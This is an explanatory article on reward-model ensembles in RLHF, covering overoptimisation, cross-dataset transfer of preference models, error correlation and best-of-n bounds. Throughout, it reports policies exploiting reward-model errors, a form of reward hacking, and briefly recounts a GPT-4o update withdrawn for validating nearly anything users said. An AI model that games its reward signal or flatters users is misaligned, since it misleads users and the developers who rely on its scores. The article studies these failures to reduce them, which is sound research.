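# Ensembles of Reward Models Trained on Different Preference Data

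## What is a reward model, and how does optimisation expose its errors?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how much people would prefer that response to the alternatives. Developers train it on comparisons made by people or AI systems, then use its scores to improve a language model, called the policy. The scores are most reliable for responses similar to those in the training comparisons. An ensemble is a set of reward models, called members, whose scores developers combine, for instance by averaging, in the hope that their mistakes will partly cancel. In most published ensembles, the members learned from the same comparisons. Members can also learn from different preference data, with other prompts, responses or instructions to annotators. The question is how much better such an ensemble judges unfamiliar responses than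 one model does.

Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect preference data and train a reward model on it, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. RLHF drew most of the attention when ChatGPT came out, but it is now one of several training stages. Another is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program can check whether a piece of mathematics or code is right. Reward models are used for what no such program can check, such as whether a summary is good.

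### From comparisons to scores

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses, and a label recording which response an annotator preferred. Annotators often see more than two responses at once. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of reward modelling to language models, had them pick the best of four. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, had them rank between four and nine, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs.

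The usual way to turn such labels into scores is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a probability. If response A scores 2 and response B scores 1, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a 73% probability that an annotator will prefer A. A difference of 3 gives 95%, and equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the network to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible. In the 73% example, the training loss (the negative logarithm of the predicted probability) is 0.31 if the annotator chose A. If the annotator chose B, the loss is 1.31, and the next update pushes the two scores closer together.

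This formula depends only on the difference between two scores. Scores of 12 and 11 predict the same labels as 2 and 1, so each reward model can end up with a different zero point for every prompt. This is harmless when one model ranks responses to one prompt, but it makes the minimum or median of several models' scores meaningless, as *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out. The paper's remedy is a small extra term in training that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

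A single score also hides a lot of information. It combines helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, and annotators often disagree about the result. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement between annotators at 60 to 75%.

### Two ways to use the scores

The simpler way is best-of-n. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The policy's own parameters stay as they were. Reinforcement learning changes them: the training algorithm samples responses, looks up their scores and raises the probability of responses that scored well. Left alone, this can carry the policy a long way from where it began, so developers subtract a penalty and maximise

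average reward − λ × KL(policy, starting policy)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses the new policy produces, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each response has become. It is measured in nats and is zero if nothing has changed. The coefficient λ sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away. The 2019 experiments already had such a penalty. InstructGPT applied it to each token to limit the exploitation of reward-model errors, and a more recent training recipe, *RLBFF* (2025), kept it with a coefficient of 0.01.

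This objective has an exact solution, which shows the effect of λ. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/λ), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If a reward model overrates a response by one point, then at λ = 1 that response becomes 2.7 times as likely as it should be, relative to correctly scored ones. At λ = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) show more generally, in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, that the gap between optimising the true reward and optimising an imperfect copy grows exponentially with the error and with 1/λ.

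Best-of-n has no λ, but n plays a similar part. The divergence from the starting policy is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

which comes to 1.8 nats for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000. Many papers treated this as the exact value until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two possible answers, each with probability one half. However large n becomes, the most that selection can do is return the better answer every time, a divergence of log 2 or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. It is nearly exact when the n samples are very unlikely to contain the same text twice, as with long free-form answers and moderate n.

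### Overoptimisation and the gold reward model

When a developer optimises hard enough against a fixed reward model, the score tends to keep rising while the real quality of the responses levels off and then falls. This is called overoptimisation. Researchers had often seen it before 2022, but nobody had measured it carefully, because tracking true quality during optimisation would take a very large number of human labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided that expense by replacing the human labellers.

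Their stand-in was a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose scores they defined as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring one as preferred, and held back a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and checked the results with the gold model.

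The gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under best-of-n followed the curve

d × (α − β × d)

in which α sets the initial rate of improvement and β the strength of the decline, so the peak comes at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, log d takes the place of d inside the bracket. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted a run up to n = 60,000, which is better evidence than a close fit to old data. Larger proxies had a smaller β and reached higher gold scores. More comparisons helped as well, although below about 2,000 of them the proxies hardly beat chance. The KL penalty did less than one might expect. It made the policy stop earlier along the same curve without raising the curve, a result that Gao and colleagues thought might depend heavily on their training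 settings.

Because the design uses a gold reward model in place of people, it leaves out every way in which labels can fail to reflect what people want. Gao and colleagues also warn that the findings may not transfer to human judgement, because reward models correlate substantially with one another.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) applies this design to much larger models, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. It varies the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score best-of-n could reach grew roughly with the square root of log M. The paper's theory ties the achievable gain to the square root of log M or of the KL budget, whichever is smaller. By this theory, a hundredfold increase in comparisons raises the useful KL budget by only about 4.6 nats. The evidence that growth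 is slow is stronger than the evidence for its exact shape, since plain log M fitted about as well for the smallest proxy.

Outside the laboratory, developers have no gold model with which to detect these errors. Lambert's *Lecture 9* gives the example of a GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and withdrew on 28 April. The update made the model validate nearly anything a user told it, although the training run had looked healthy on the company's metrics. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends testing a policy with measures other than the reward model used to train it.

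### Why optimisation leaves the training data behind

Some of the loss would occur even on familiar responses. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. Picking the response with the highest score then selects for noise as much as for quality, so on average only half of the gain in proxy score is a gain in true quality. But Gao and colleagues show that under this kind of noise, true quality would keep rising with the proxy score, so something else must explain why it falls.

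They attribute it mainly to out-of-distribution responses and give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in the training data. At some point the extra length stops helping the user, but the score keeps rising.

Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not fix this. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons between responses from the starting policy. A network of limited capacity cannot match human preferences everywhere, so training finds the best fit for the responses in the data, which is generally not the best fit for the responses of a later policy. Ackermann and colleagues therefore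 retrained the reward model partway through reinforcement learning, giving more weight to old comparisons whose responses the current policy was more likely to produce. In a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter policy, their method raised the win rate against reference summaries, as judged by a gold reward model, from 63% under standard reinforcement learning to 74%. The method also measures the KL penalty from the newer policy instead of the original one, and in a single-run comparison that change alone accounted for about two thirds of the improvement.

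Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, show that the average scoring error on the new policy's responses is at most the root-mean-square error on the training data times a factor C. C is the root mean square, over the training data, of the ratio of each example's new probability to its old one. For example, a reward model that is right about 99% of the training responses and wrong by a full point, on a scale from 0 to 1, about the other 1% has a root-mean-square error of only 0.1. If optimisation then shifts the policy until half of its responses are of the misjudged kind, C is about 5 and the average error is 0.5.

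### How preference data can differ

Tang and colleagues split C into a part for changes in the prompts and a part for changes in the responses. Preference datasets can also differ in their labels. Ackermann and colleagues write the probability of a training example as the probability of the prompt, times the probability of the two responses given that prompt, times the probability that an annotator prefers one response to the other. A preference distribution combines all three factors, and a change in any of them can make a reward model less accurate on another dataset.

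Preference datasets can differ in their prompts, as when one contains forum posts to summarise and another contains requests for help with code. Two datasets can also share prompts but take responses from models of different strength, or share both prompts and responses but use annotators who reward different things. Eisenstein and colleagues found that summarisation policies tuned for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too brief, while those tuned for summary quality wrote summaries that were too wordy. The two experiments also used different source texts, so the labelling criteria may not be the only cause.

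Differences in labels are harder to fix than differences in prompts or responses. Collecting more varied data can fill a gap in either of those, because annotators who share the same standards would agree on the missing labels. But if one group of annotators rewards brevity and another rewards detail, the same response has two correct scores, and more data cannot reconcile them.

### Same-data and mixed-data ensembles

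In a same-data ensemble, every member learns from the same comparisons. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models with identical data and settings but different random seeds, which changed only the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. Eisenstein and colleagues also varied the seed of pretraining, the earlier stage in which a network learns from general text. The members of such an ensemble are like five trainee examiners who learn to mark from the same teacher's graded essays. Each trainee makes different mistakes, and averaging their marks reduces the effect of these. But if the teacher favoured long introductions, all five are likely to favour them too, and averaging will not remove that bias.

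Each member of a mixed-data ensemble is trained on a different preference distribution: for example, one on chat conversations, one on summaries, and one on comparisons that annotators judged on accuracy alone. Because the members were trained on different examples, one may give a low score to a flawed response that another overrates. But their training data also reflect different criteria for a good response, so disagreement alone doesn't show whether any member has made a mistake.

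## How well does a reward model trained on one preference dataset judge another?

The reward models in a mixed-data ensemble often have to score text unlike anything in their own training data. Researchers usually measure how well they do this by pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the response that annotators preferred. Random guessing gives 50%, and perfect accuracy is rarely possible because annotators often disagree.

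### Five datasets, five reward models

In *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models that differed only in their preference data. Each started from Pythia, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, and learned from 17,106 comparisons. The datasets were Anthropic's Helpful (where the more helpful response is preferred) and Harmless (where the less harmful one is preferred), OASST1 (conversations with an assistant), WebGPT (answers researched on the web) and Summarize (summaries). The table gives each model's pairwise accuracy, in per cent, on held-out pairs from every dataset.

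| Trained on | Helpful | Harmless | OASST1 | WebGPT | Summarize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 66.8 | 35.9 | 62.9 | 60.1 | 53.3 |
| Harmless | 35.7 | 67.2 | 43.1 | 38.4 | 47.2 |
| OASST1 | 59.1 | 43.3 | 66.6 | 66.3 | 55.8 |
| WebGPT | 61.0 | 41.1 | 64.0 | 67.4 | 49.1 |
| Summarize | 60.1 | 42.6 | 58.7 | 60.4 | 58.4 |

Before any preference training, the model scored about 50% on every dataset. Zeng and colleagues conclude that training on one dataset damages accuracy on the others, but in their table nearly all of the damage occurs in pairs that include Harmless. The eight scores that pair Harmless with another dataset average 41%. The only other score below 50% is the 49.1% on Summarize after training on WebGPT, which is within sampling error of chance.

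Unfamiliar text alone should not push a model far below chance, because a model that detected nothing useful in a pair would still be right about half the time. At 36%, the Helpful model must be detecting something that matters to the Harmless annotators but scoring it in the opposite direction. Reversing all its choices would make it right on 64% of Harmless pairs, only three points below the model trained on Harmless. Reversing the Harmless model's choices on Helpful pairs has a similar effect, so the two models seem to have learned much the same distinction but score it in opposite directions. This would make sense if many Harmless prompts ask for something dangerous, since a full answer is then more helpful and a refusal less harmful. These losses in accuracy reflect conflicting preferences, and Zeng and colleagues found that even a single model trained on all five datasets reached only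 53% on Harmless.

Reward models transferred much better among the other four datasets. The twelve cross-dataset scores average 59.2%, which is 5.6 points below the 64.8% average for models tested on the dataset they were trained on. Training on one of these datasets nearly always helped with the others. On the WebGPT test, the OASST1 model came within about a point of the WebGPT model. Unfamiliar text probably explains much of the shortfall, although milder differences in what annotators rewarded could produce the same numbers.

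### Shifted prompts and shifted responses

Measuring the effect of unfamiliar text by itself requires changing the text while keeping the correct label the same. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) did this in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* by machine-translating prompts, responses or both into French, Spanish and German. They tested one reward model, built on the DeBERTa language model and trained on data that included English summaries.

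They also measured calibration. If a well-calibrated model gives one response in each of 100 pairs an 80% chance of being preferred, it should be right about 80 times. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten groups of predictions, which are grouped by confidence and weighted by size.

| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
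| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, more than three times the drop from translating the prompts. It also worsened calibration, which translating the prompts slightly improved. Some of the loss may come from the translation itself, which can blur the differences in wording that annotators had noticed.

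In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues randomly inserted, deleted or replaced words. When they changed a small share of the words in the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. When they changed most of the words, confidence also fell sharply, and calibration was better than on the original text. Those responses were close to nonsense, however, and LeVine and colleagues doubt that the original labels still applied. The mild case is more worrying for policy optimisation, because a policy's new responses are usually fluent text that differs somewhat from the training data. Optimisation also changes responses far more than prompts, and this model was more sensitive to changes in the responses.

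Even random prompts lowered accuracy less than LeVine and colleagues expected. The model apparently based many of its choices on the responses alone.

They also tried to detect shifted inputs from the scores, using the quantity

−log(e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B)))

which is high when both responses score low. Given one ordinary pair and one with translated responses, this would pick out the translated pair about 73% of the time, against 50% for guessing. For translated prompts the figure was 63%. The detector relies on the absolute level of the scores, which the Bradley-Terry formula leaves undetermined, so it may not carry over to other reward models.

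High accuracy on familiar data doesn't guarantee transfer either. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared ordinary reward models with those implicit in direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains the policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model, but one can still score a response by how much more probable the training made it. They trained both kinds of model on one of three datasets and tested them on that dataset and five others, using three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. On familiar data the two kinds were evenly matched, with the ordinary reward model ahead in 52% of comparisons. On the unfamiliar datasets it was ahead in over 90%, and the implicit model's accuracy was 3 points lower on average and 7 at worst.

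The difference also appeared in the policies trained with these models. Lin and colleagues used each kind of model to label new responses for two further rounds of training. The policy trained on the ordinary reward model's labels won 13.9% of comparisons with GPT-4, and the policy trained on the other model's labels won 11.1%.

### Cross-dataset accuracy in larger models

These reward models are small or old by current standards. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter models from the Llama and Qwen families. They tested each model only on datasets from the category it was trained on, either helpfulness or harmlessness, which rules out the direct conflict seen in the five-dataset table. The helpfulness datasets were Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback. Llama models trained on each dataset's original labels had the following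 accuracies.

| Trained on | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3 | 64.7 | 77.3 |

No score is below chance, but a reward model trained on another dataset scores 8.2 points lower on average than the specialist trained on the dataset being tested. In the Qwen family, the average gap is 8.7 points. Using larger models has evidently not eliminated the gap.

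Across both model families, reward models tested on the three harmlessness datasets (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL) scored on average only 2 points lower when they had been trained on a different dataset. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the models trained on other datasets scored higher. A Llama model trained on RAIL scored 96.5% there, against 89.3% for the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself.

Le and colleagues report large differences between the datasets. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and HelpSteer3's prompts are more than three times as long. Anthropic's annotators simply chose between two responses, several people gave graded preferences for HelpSteer3, and GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback. Because the prompts, responses and labels all differ, the experiment cannot show how much of the loss each one causes.

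They report that the preferred response is the longer one in 59% of Anthropic Helpful pairs and 43% of Anthropic Harmless pairs. A rule that always chose the longer response would therefore do better than chance on Helpful and worse than chance on Harmless. The reversal that Zeng and colleagues recorded is much larger, so length can explain only part of the conflict between the two datasets.

### Learning from a weaker model's labels

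Le and colleagues designed the experiment to study weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They split each training set in half and trained a weak teacher, of 1 or 1.7 billion parameters, on the original labels of the first half. The teacher then estimated the probability of each preference in the second half, and an 8-billion-parameter student learned from those estimates alone. They compared the student's accuracy with the teacher's on the source dataset and on the two others in the category. The figures are averages over three random seeds.

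Some gains on the source dataset did not fully carry over to other datasets. The Llama student trained on Anthropic Harmless beat its teacher by 3.1 points on that dataset but only matched it on RAIL. The one trained on UltraFeedback gained 1.7 points there but only 0.6 on Anthropic Helpful. With a variant of the method that encourages the student to make confident predictions, a Qwen student gained 1.2 points on PKU-SafeRLHF but lost 0.4 on Anthropic Harmless.

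But such failures were less common than the paper's title suggests. With the plain method, students outperformed their teachers on unseen datasets in 22 of 24 cases. Their average gain was 2.4 points on unseen datasets and 1.2 on the source dataset.

Fitting the source labels more closely sometimes made transfer worse. In SEAM, a strong model writes out reasons based on general principles, and a weak model uses them to choose a label. A Llama student trained this way on HelpSteer3 prompts scored 15.7 points below its teacher on HelpSteer3. On Anthropic Helpful, it reached 62.9%, compared with 61.0% for the model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels.

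The remedy that Le and colleagues propose, representation anchoring, tries to limit how much the student specialises. As a language model reads a response, it computes a vector for each token, and the reward model derives its score from the vectors in the final layer. Anchoring keeps a frozen copy of the original language model and penalises the student for moving away from it:

loss = preference loss + λ × mean squared distance between the two models' vectors

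The distance covers only the tokens of the two responses. The smallest of the three λ values they tried, 0.0001, worked best. Anchoring added about 14% to training time in a typical run, but the finished model takes no extra compute to use.

Anchoring raised accuracy on unseen datasets in 18 of 24 cases compared with the plain method. The largest improvement was for the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, whose accuracy on Anthropic Helpful rose from 54.4% to 61.2%. For the Qwen student trained and tested on the same datasets, anchoring lowered accuracy from 59.4% to 56.8%.

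On average, students trained by the plain method were 6.4 points less accurate on an unseen dataset than a strong model trained on that dataset's original labels. Anchoring reduced this gap to 5.5 points. Le and colleagues attributed 5.2 points of the plain students' gap to moving between datasets, since even strong models trained on the source dataset's original labels fell short by that much, and the other 1.2 points to learning from weak labels. Anchoring cut the loss from weak labels to 0.2 points but left the larger loss from moving between datasets unchanged. They applied anchoring only to students of weak teachers, so it is unknown whether it would help a model trained on the original labels.

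Reward models also do worse on another dataset when they have to choose the best of several responses. In a best-of-4 test on UltraFeedback, the plain Llama student trained on UltraFeedback chose the top response 53.6% of the time. The students trained on HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Helpful did so 45.2% and 44.2% of the time. Anchoring raised all three scores by 1 to 4 points.

### One reward model, several preferences

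In all these tests, the correct label depends on which dataset a pair comes from, and the prompt may give no clue to the annotators' criteria. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested an easier situation, in which the prompt indicates what kind of response the user wants.

For each of 1,097 tasks in chat, writing, reasoning and safety, Zhou and Li had language models write four responses that differed clearly in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote four new prompts, each designed to make a different response the right choice. For example, one task asks about the meaning of armed robbery. The terse, formal response suits a prompt requesting a precise legal definition, while the chatty one suits a prompt requesting an explanation to use with teenagers at a community workshop. Zhou and Li added two paraphrases of every prompt, for a total of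 twelve prompts per task.

The reward model has to give the matching response the highest score of the four, so chance accuracy is 25%. A model that always scored the same kind of response highest, such as the formal one, would also get exactly 25%. Accuracy above 25% therefore shows that the model is adjusting its ranking to the prompt.

The most accurate of the 24 reward models, at 49.27%, was Qwen3-235B, a general language model that Zhou and Li prompted to rank the four responses. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a dedicated reward model with about a thirtieth of the parameters, scored 49.16%. It was also much more consistent, giving the same ranking for all three wordings of a prompt 58% of the time, against 16% for Qwen3-235B. Skywork's accuracy ranged from 56% on chat to 42% on reasoning. Zhou and Li suggest that mathematical derivations and code explanations leave less room for differences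 in style.

The benchmark also supports Lin and colleagues' finding about DPO. Of two Tulu 3 models, the ordinary reward model scored 39% and the DPO model 31%.

Language models wrote the prompts and responses and did most of the quality control, with a manual check of a fifth of the tasks. Zhou and Li give no human score, so it is unclear how far above 49% a better reward model could score. They also had no control over what data the 24 models were trained on, so RMGAP does not measure transfer from one preference dataset to another. It does show that current reward models often fail to apply the right criterion even when the prompt makes it clear.

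## Why might models trained on different preferences transfer better together?

If an ensemble judges unfamiliar responses better than its members do, the reason must be how their mistakes combine, because combining reward models doesn't give any of them new training data. Independent errors partly cancel in an average. Members trained on other data can outvote a shortcut learned from one dataset, such as scoring longer answers higher. A new domain may also be a mixture of domains that different members already cover. Most of the theory behind these three arguments predates reward models or isn't specific to them, and much of the experimental evidence comes from image classifiers.

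### Independent errors cancel

Suppose each of J members scores a response as its true quality plus an error. For a given prompt, subtract each member's average error, which shifts all responses equally and so cannot change their ranking. Let s² be the variance of what remains, and p the average correlation between two members' errors. The variance of the sum of the J errors contains J terms of s² and J(J − 1) terms of p × s², one for each ordered pair of members. Dividing by J² gives the error variance of the mean:

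s² × (1/J + ((J − 1)/J) × p)

From this formula, Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, derive the effective ensemble size, the number of independent members that would give the same variance:

J / (1 + (J − 1) × p)

With five members and s² = 1, the mean has an error variance of 0.84 and an effective size of 1.19 at p = 0.8, so the four extra models help very little. At p = 0.2, the variance is 0.36 and the effective size is 2.78. The variance never falls below p × s², however many members are added, so at p = 0.8 even a thousand members are equivalent to only 1.25 independent ones.

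Correlations in real ensembles seem fairly high. Afrin and Shihab measured an effective size of about 1.5 for four evaluators from a pool spanning three model families, which implies a p of roughly 0.56. They had no true quality scores and measured errors against another learned evaluator. Noise in that evaluator is indistinguishable from an error shared by all members, so the real effective size may be higher. They did not vary the members' preference data separately.

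### Do different training data make errors less correlated?

The best direct test used image classifiers. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, paired each of 82 classifiers with a standard model, ResNet-50, and counted the test images that only one of the two classified correctly. This count was lowest when the two models differed only in their random starting values. It was higher when they differed in training settings, architecture or training objective, increasing in that order, and highest when they were trained on different large datasets.

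The gains from averaging rose in the same order. ResNet-50 classified 76.5% of the images correctly, and ALIGN, which was trained on other data, 75.5%. Averaging their predictions raised accuracy to 83.4%. Models trained on different data also specialised. CLIP did better on man-made objects and ResNet-50 on nature, and each tended to be more confident when it alone was right. A simple average therefore works well, because the more confident prediction outweighs the other.

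This experiment provides limited evidence about reward models for two reasons. The pairs whose errors overlapped least usually differed in training objective as well as data, so the low overlap cannot be attributed to data alone. The test images also came from ImageNet, which ResNet-50 was trained on, so they were not out-of-distribution for that model.

For shifted test data, Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, split the expected squared error of an average of M models into

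bias² + variance/M + ((M − 1)/M) × covariance

Here the bias is the error of the average prediction over all possible training runs. The variance and covariance describe how individual runs vary around that average. A mistake that every run makes therefore counts as bias here, but as correlation in Afrin and Shihab's formula.

Ramé and colleagues show, for very wide networks and under simplifying assumptions, that the variance grows as test inputs move away from the training inputs. Training constrains predictions less on distant inputs, so different runs disagree more and averaging removes more error. This is the main reason to expect an ensemble to help more on unfamiliar responses than on familiar ones. Averaging does not reduce bias, which grows when the correct labels change or when test inputs lie entirely outside the training data. As the theory predicts, averaging failed on a set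 of coloured digits where the link between colour and label reverses at test time.

In this analysis, all the members learn from the same source, so they have the same bias. Members trained on different preference datasets can have different biases. If one overrates a response by a point and another underrates it by a point, their average is correct. Training more seeds on either dataset alone would not have corrected the error.

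### The price of splitting the data

Lower correlation usually comes with higher error in each member, because each is trained on less data. Suppose that training five members on separate parts of the data lowers p from 0.8 to 0.4 but raises each member's error variance from 1 to 1.5. The mean then has a variance of 0.78, slightly better than the 0.84 of the same-data ensemble. If each member's variance rises to 2, the mean's variance is 1.04, which is worse than both the same-data ensemble and a single model trained on everything. The two ensembles perform equally well when the members trained on separate data each have a variance of about 1.6.

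Whether a real split stays below that point depends on how fast errors shrink with more data. If error variance is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, a member trained on a fifth of them has a variance of 5. Averaging five such members only brings the variance back to 1, even if their errors are fully independent. Zhang, Duchi and Wainwright (2013) proved a similar result for a classical regression method in *Divide and Conquer Kernel Ridge Regression*. They split a dataset at random, fitted each part separately and averaged the fits. As long as there were not too many parts, the error shrank at the best rate achievable by any method on the whole dataset. The advantage of splitting was faster computation. For reward models, each member's variance may rise less than fivefold, since Aouad and colleagues found that best-of-n quality improves very slowly with more comparisons.

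Experiments on neural networks suggest that splitting a single dataset among ensemble members helps little. In *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020) trained each ensemble member on a random resample of the training set, which repeats some examples and omits others. The resulting ensembles were no better than simpler baselines, even after an adjustment for the omitted examples.

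Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, studied the trade-off more broadly, starting from the identity that an ensemble's loss equals the average loss of its members minus a term for how much their predictions differ. In nearly 600 ensembles of classifiers, they added a training term that pushed the members' predictions apart or together. Pushing them apart helped small networks but harmed large ones, because large networks are already right and confident about most inputs, and forced disagreement mainly makes those predictions worse. In a second study, with over 1,000 ensembles, mixing architectures gave a slight gain, but using stronger members gave a much larger one, even though their predictions differed less.

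Abe and colleagues note an exception in earlier work, where ensemble members had access to additional training data. A mixed-data ensemble fits this exception if each dataset adds comparisons that the others lack, but not if a developer divides one dataset among the members. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), for example, divided one dataset in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, training five preference models on separate sets of prompts from UltraFeedback. The models saw different prompts but learned from the same labelling process, and Formenti and colleagues caution that they may all agree on a wrong preference.

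### How far best-of-n overrates its choice

An error variance describes a typical response, but best-of-n favours responses that the ensemble overrates. For K responses, Afrin and Shihab prove that the expected overrating of the chosen response is at most

sqrt(2 × v × log K)

where v is the variance of the mean error if errors are normally distributed, and log is the natural logarithm. For other distributions v has to be a somewhat larger number that limits how often extreme errors occur.

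The proof starts from the fact that the chosen response cannot be overrated by more than the largest of the K errors. For any positive number t, e^(t × largest error) is at most the sum of e^(t × error) over all K responses, and for normal errors each term averages e^(t²v/2). Taking logarithms shows that the expected largest error is at most (log K)/t + t × v/2. Setting t to sqrt(2 × log K / v) minimizes this expression and gives the bound.

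The table applies the bound to the examples above, with K = 64.

| Ensemble | Member variance | p | Variance of mean | Bound on overrating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | – | 1 | 2.88 |
| Five members | 1 | 0.8 | 0.84 | 2.64 |
| Five members | 1 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 1.73 |
| Five members | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.78 | 2.55 |
| Five members | 2 | 0.4 | 1.04 | 2.94 |

Because the logarithm grows slowly, a lower variance allows a choice among many more responses for the same bound. At a variance of 0.84, the bound is 2.64 for 64 responses. The ensemble with a variance of 0.36 could choose among 16,384 responses before its bound reached that value.

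These figures are upper bounds on the overrating. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations with normal errors and up to 32 responses, the actual overrating never exceeded 56% of the bound. Their bound on the quality lost by not choosing the best response is twice the figure in the table, and the simulated loss stayed below 12% of that bound.

A test on real evaluators found an effect in the same direction. Afrin and Shihab had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, then had five evaluators choose among them, individually and together. The average of all five picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the evaluators did individually (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The average also overrated the answers it picked by less. The language model solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so there were few correct answers to choose from.

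The bound assumes that v describes the responses being searched. This is reasonable for best-of-n with a fixed policy. In reinforcement learning, the policy moves towards responses on which the errors may be larger and more alike, and the v measured at the start no longer applies.

### What a growing ensemble converges to

Monteiro Paes and colleagues study policies that maximise the average score of an ensemble of n reward models under a KL penalty. They treat the members as independent draws from a distribution of possible training runs. In Theorem 3, they prove that as n grows, the policy's true reward converges to that of a policy optimised against the average over all possible runs. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many members.

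As the ensemble grows, its policy approaches the right one if the members' errors average to zero on every response. If the average over all runs overrates flattery, a larger ensemble brings the policy closer to one that flatters. The error of that average is the p × s² term in the variance formula, which remains however large J becomes.

The convergence can also be slow in practice. The theorem relies on a bound that multiplies the members' scoring error by a constant that depends on λ, the strength of the KL penalty. If scores lie between −1 and 1, the worst-case constant is about 7 at λ = 1 and about 5 billion at λ = 0.1. Real cases may be far from the worst case, but the theorem guarantees little for a small ensemble under a weak penalty. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test ensembles experimentally.

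When the members of an ensemble share a dataset and differ only in random seed, adding members brings their average closer to a limit that still contains every bias the models learn from that dataset. If each new member also used a newly drawn dataset, the limit would be an average over datasets, and biases peculiar to one dataset would shrink. With three fixed datasets, however, adding seeds only brings the ensemble closer to the average of those three.

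Errors that all the members share remain in either case. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point in particular to fine-tuning every member from the same base model, which can give them correlated errors. For example, the five reward models of Zeng and colleagues were all fine-tuned from Pythia. If Pythia's pretraining left it unable to recognise some kind of factual mistake, and none of the five datasets corrected this, all five members will miss that kind of mistake.

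### Outvoting shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* that an ensemble can do well even if its members rely on shortcuts, provided they rely on different ones.

In their example, the training photographs show camels with brown fur on sand, cows with dotted fur on grass, and black dogs on a floor. One classifier learns the animal's shape and the background, and another learns its shape and fur. The test photograph shows a brown dog on grass. The first classifier gives dog 0.4, cow 0.6 and camel 0, and the second gives dog 0.4, cow 0 and camel 0.6. Both are wrong, but their average correctly ranks dog first, with 0.4 against 0.3 each for cow and camel.

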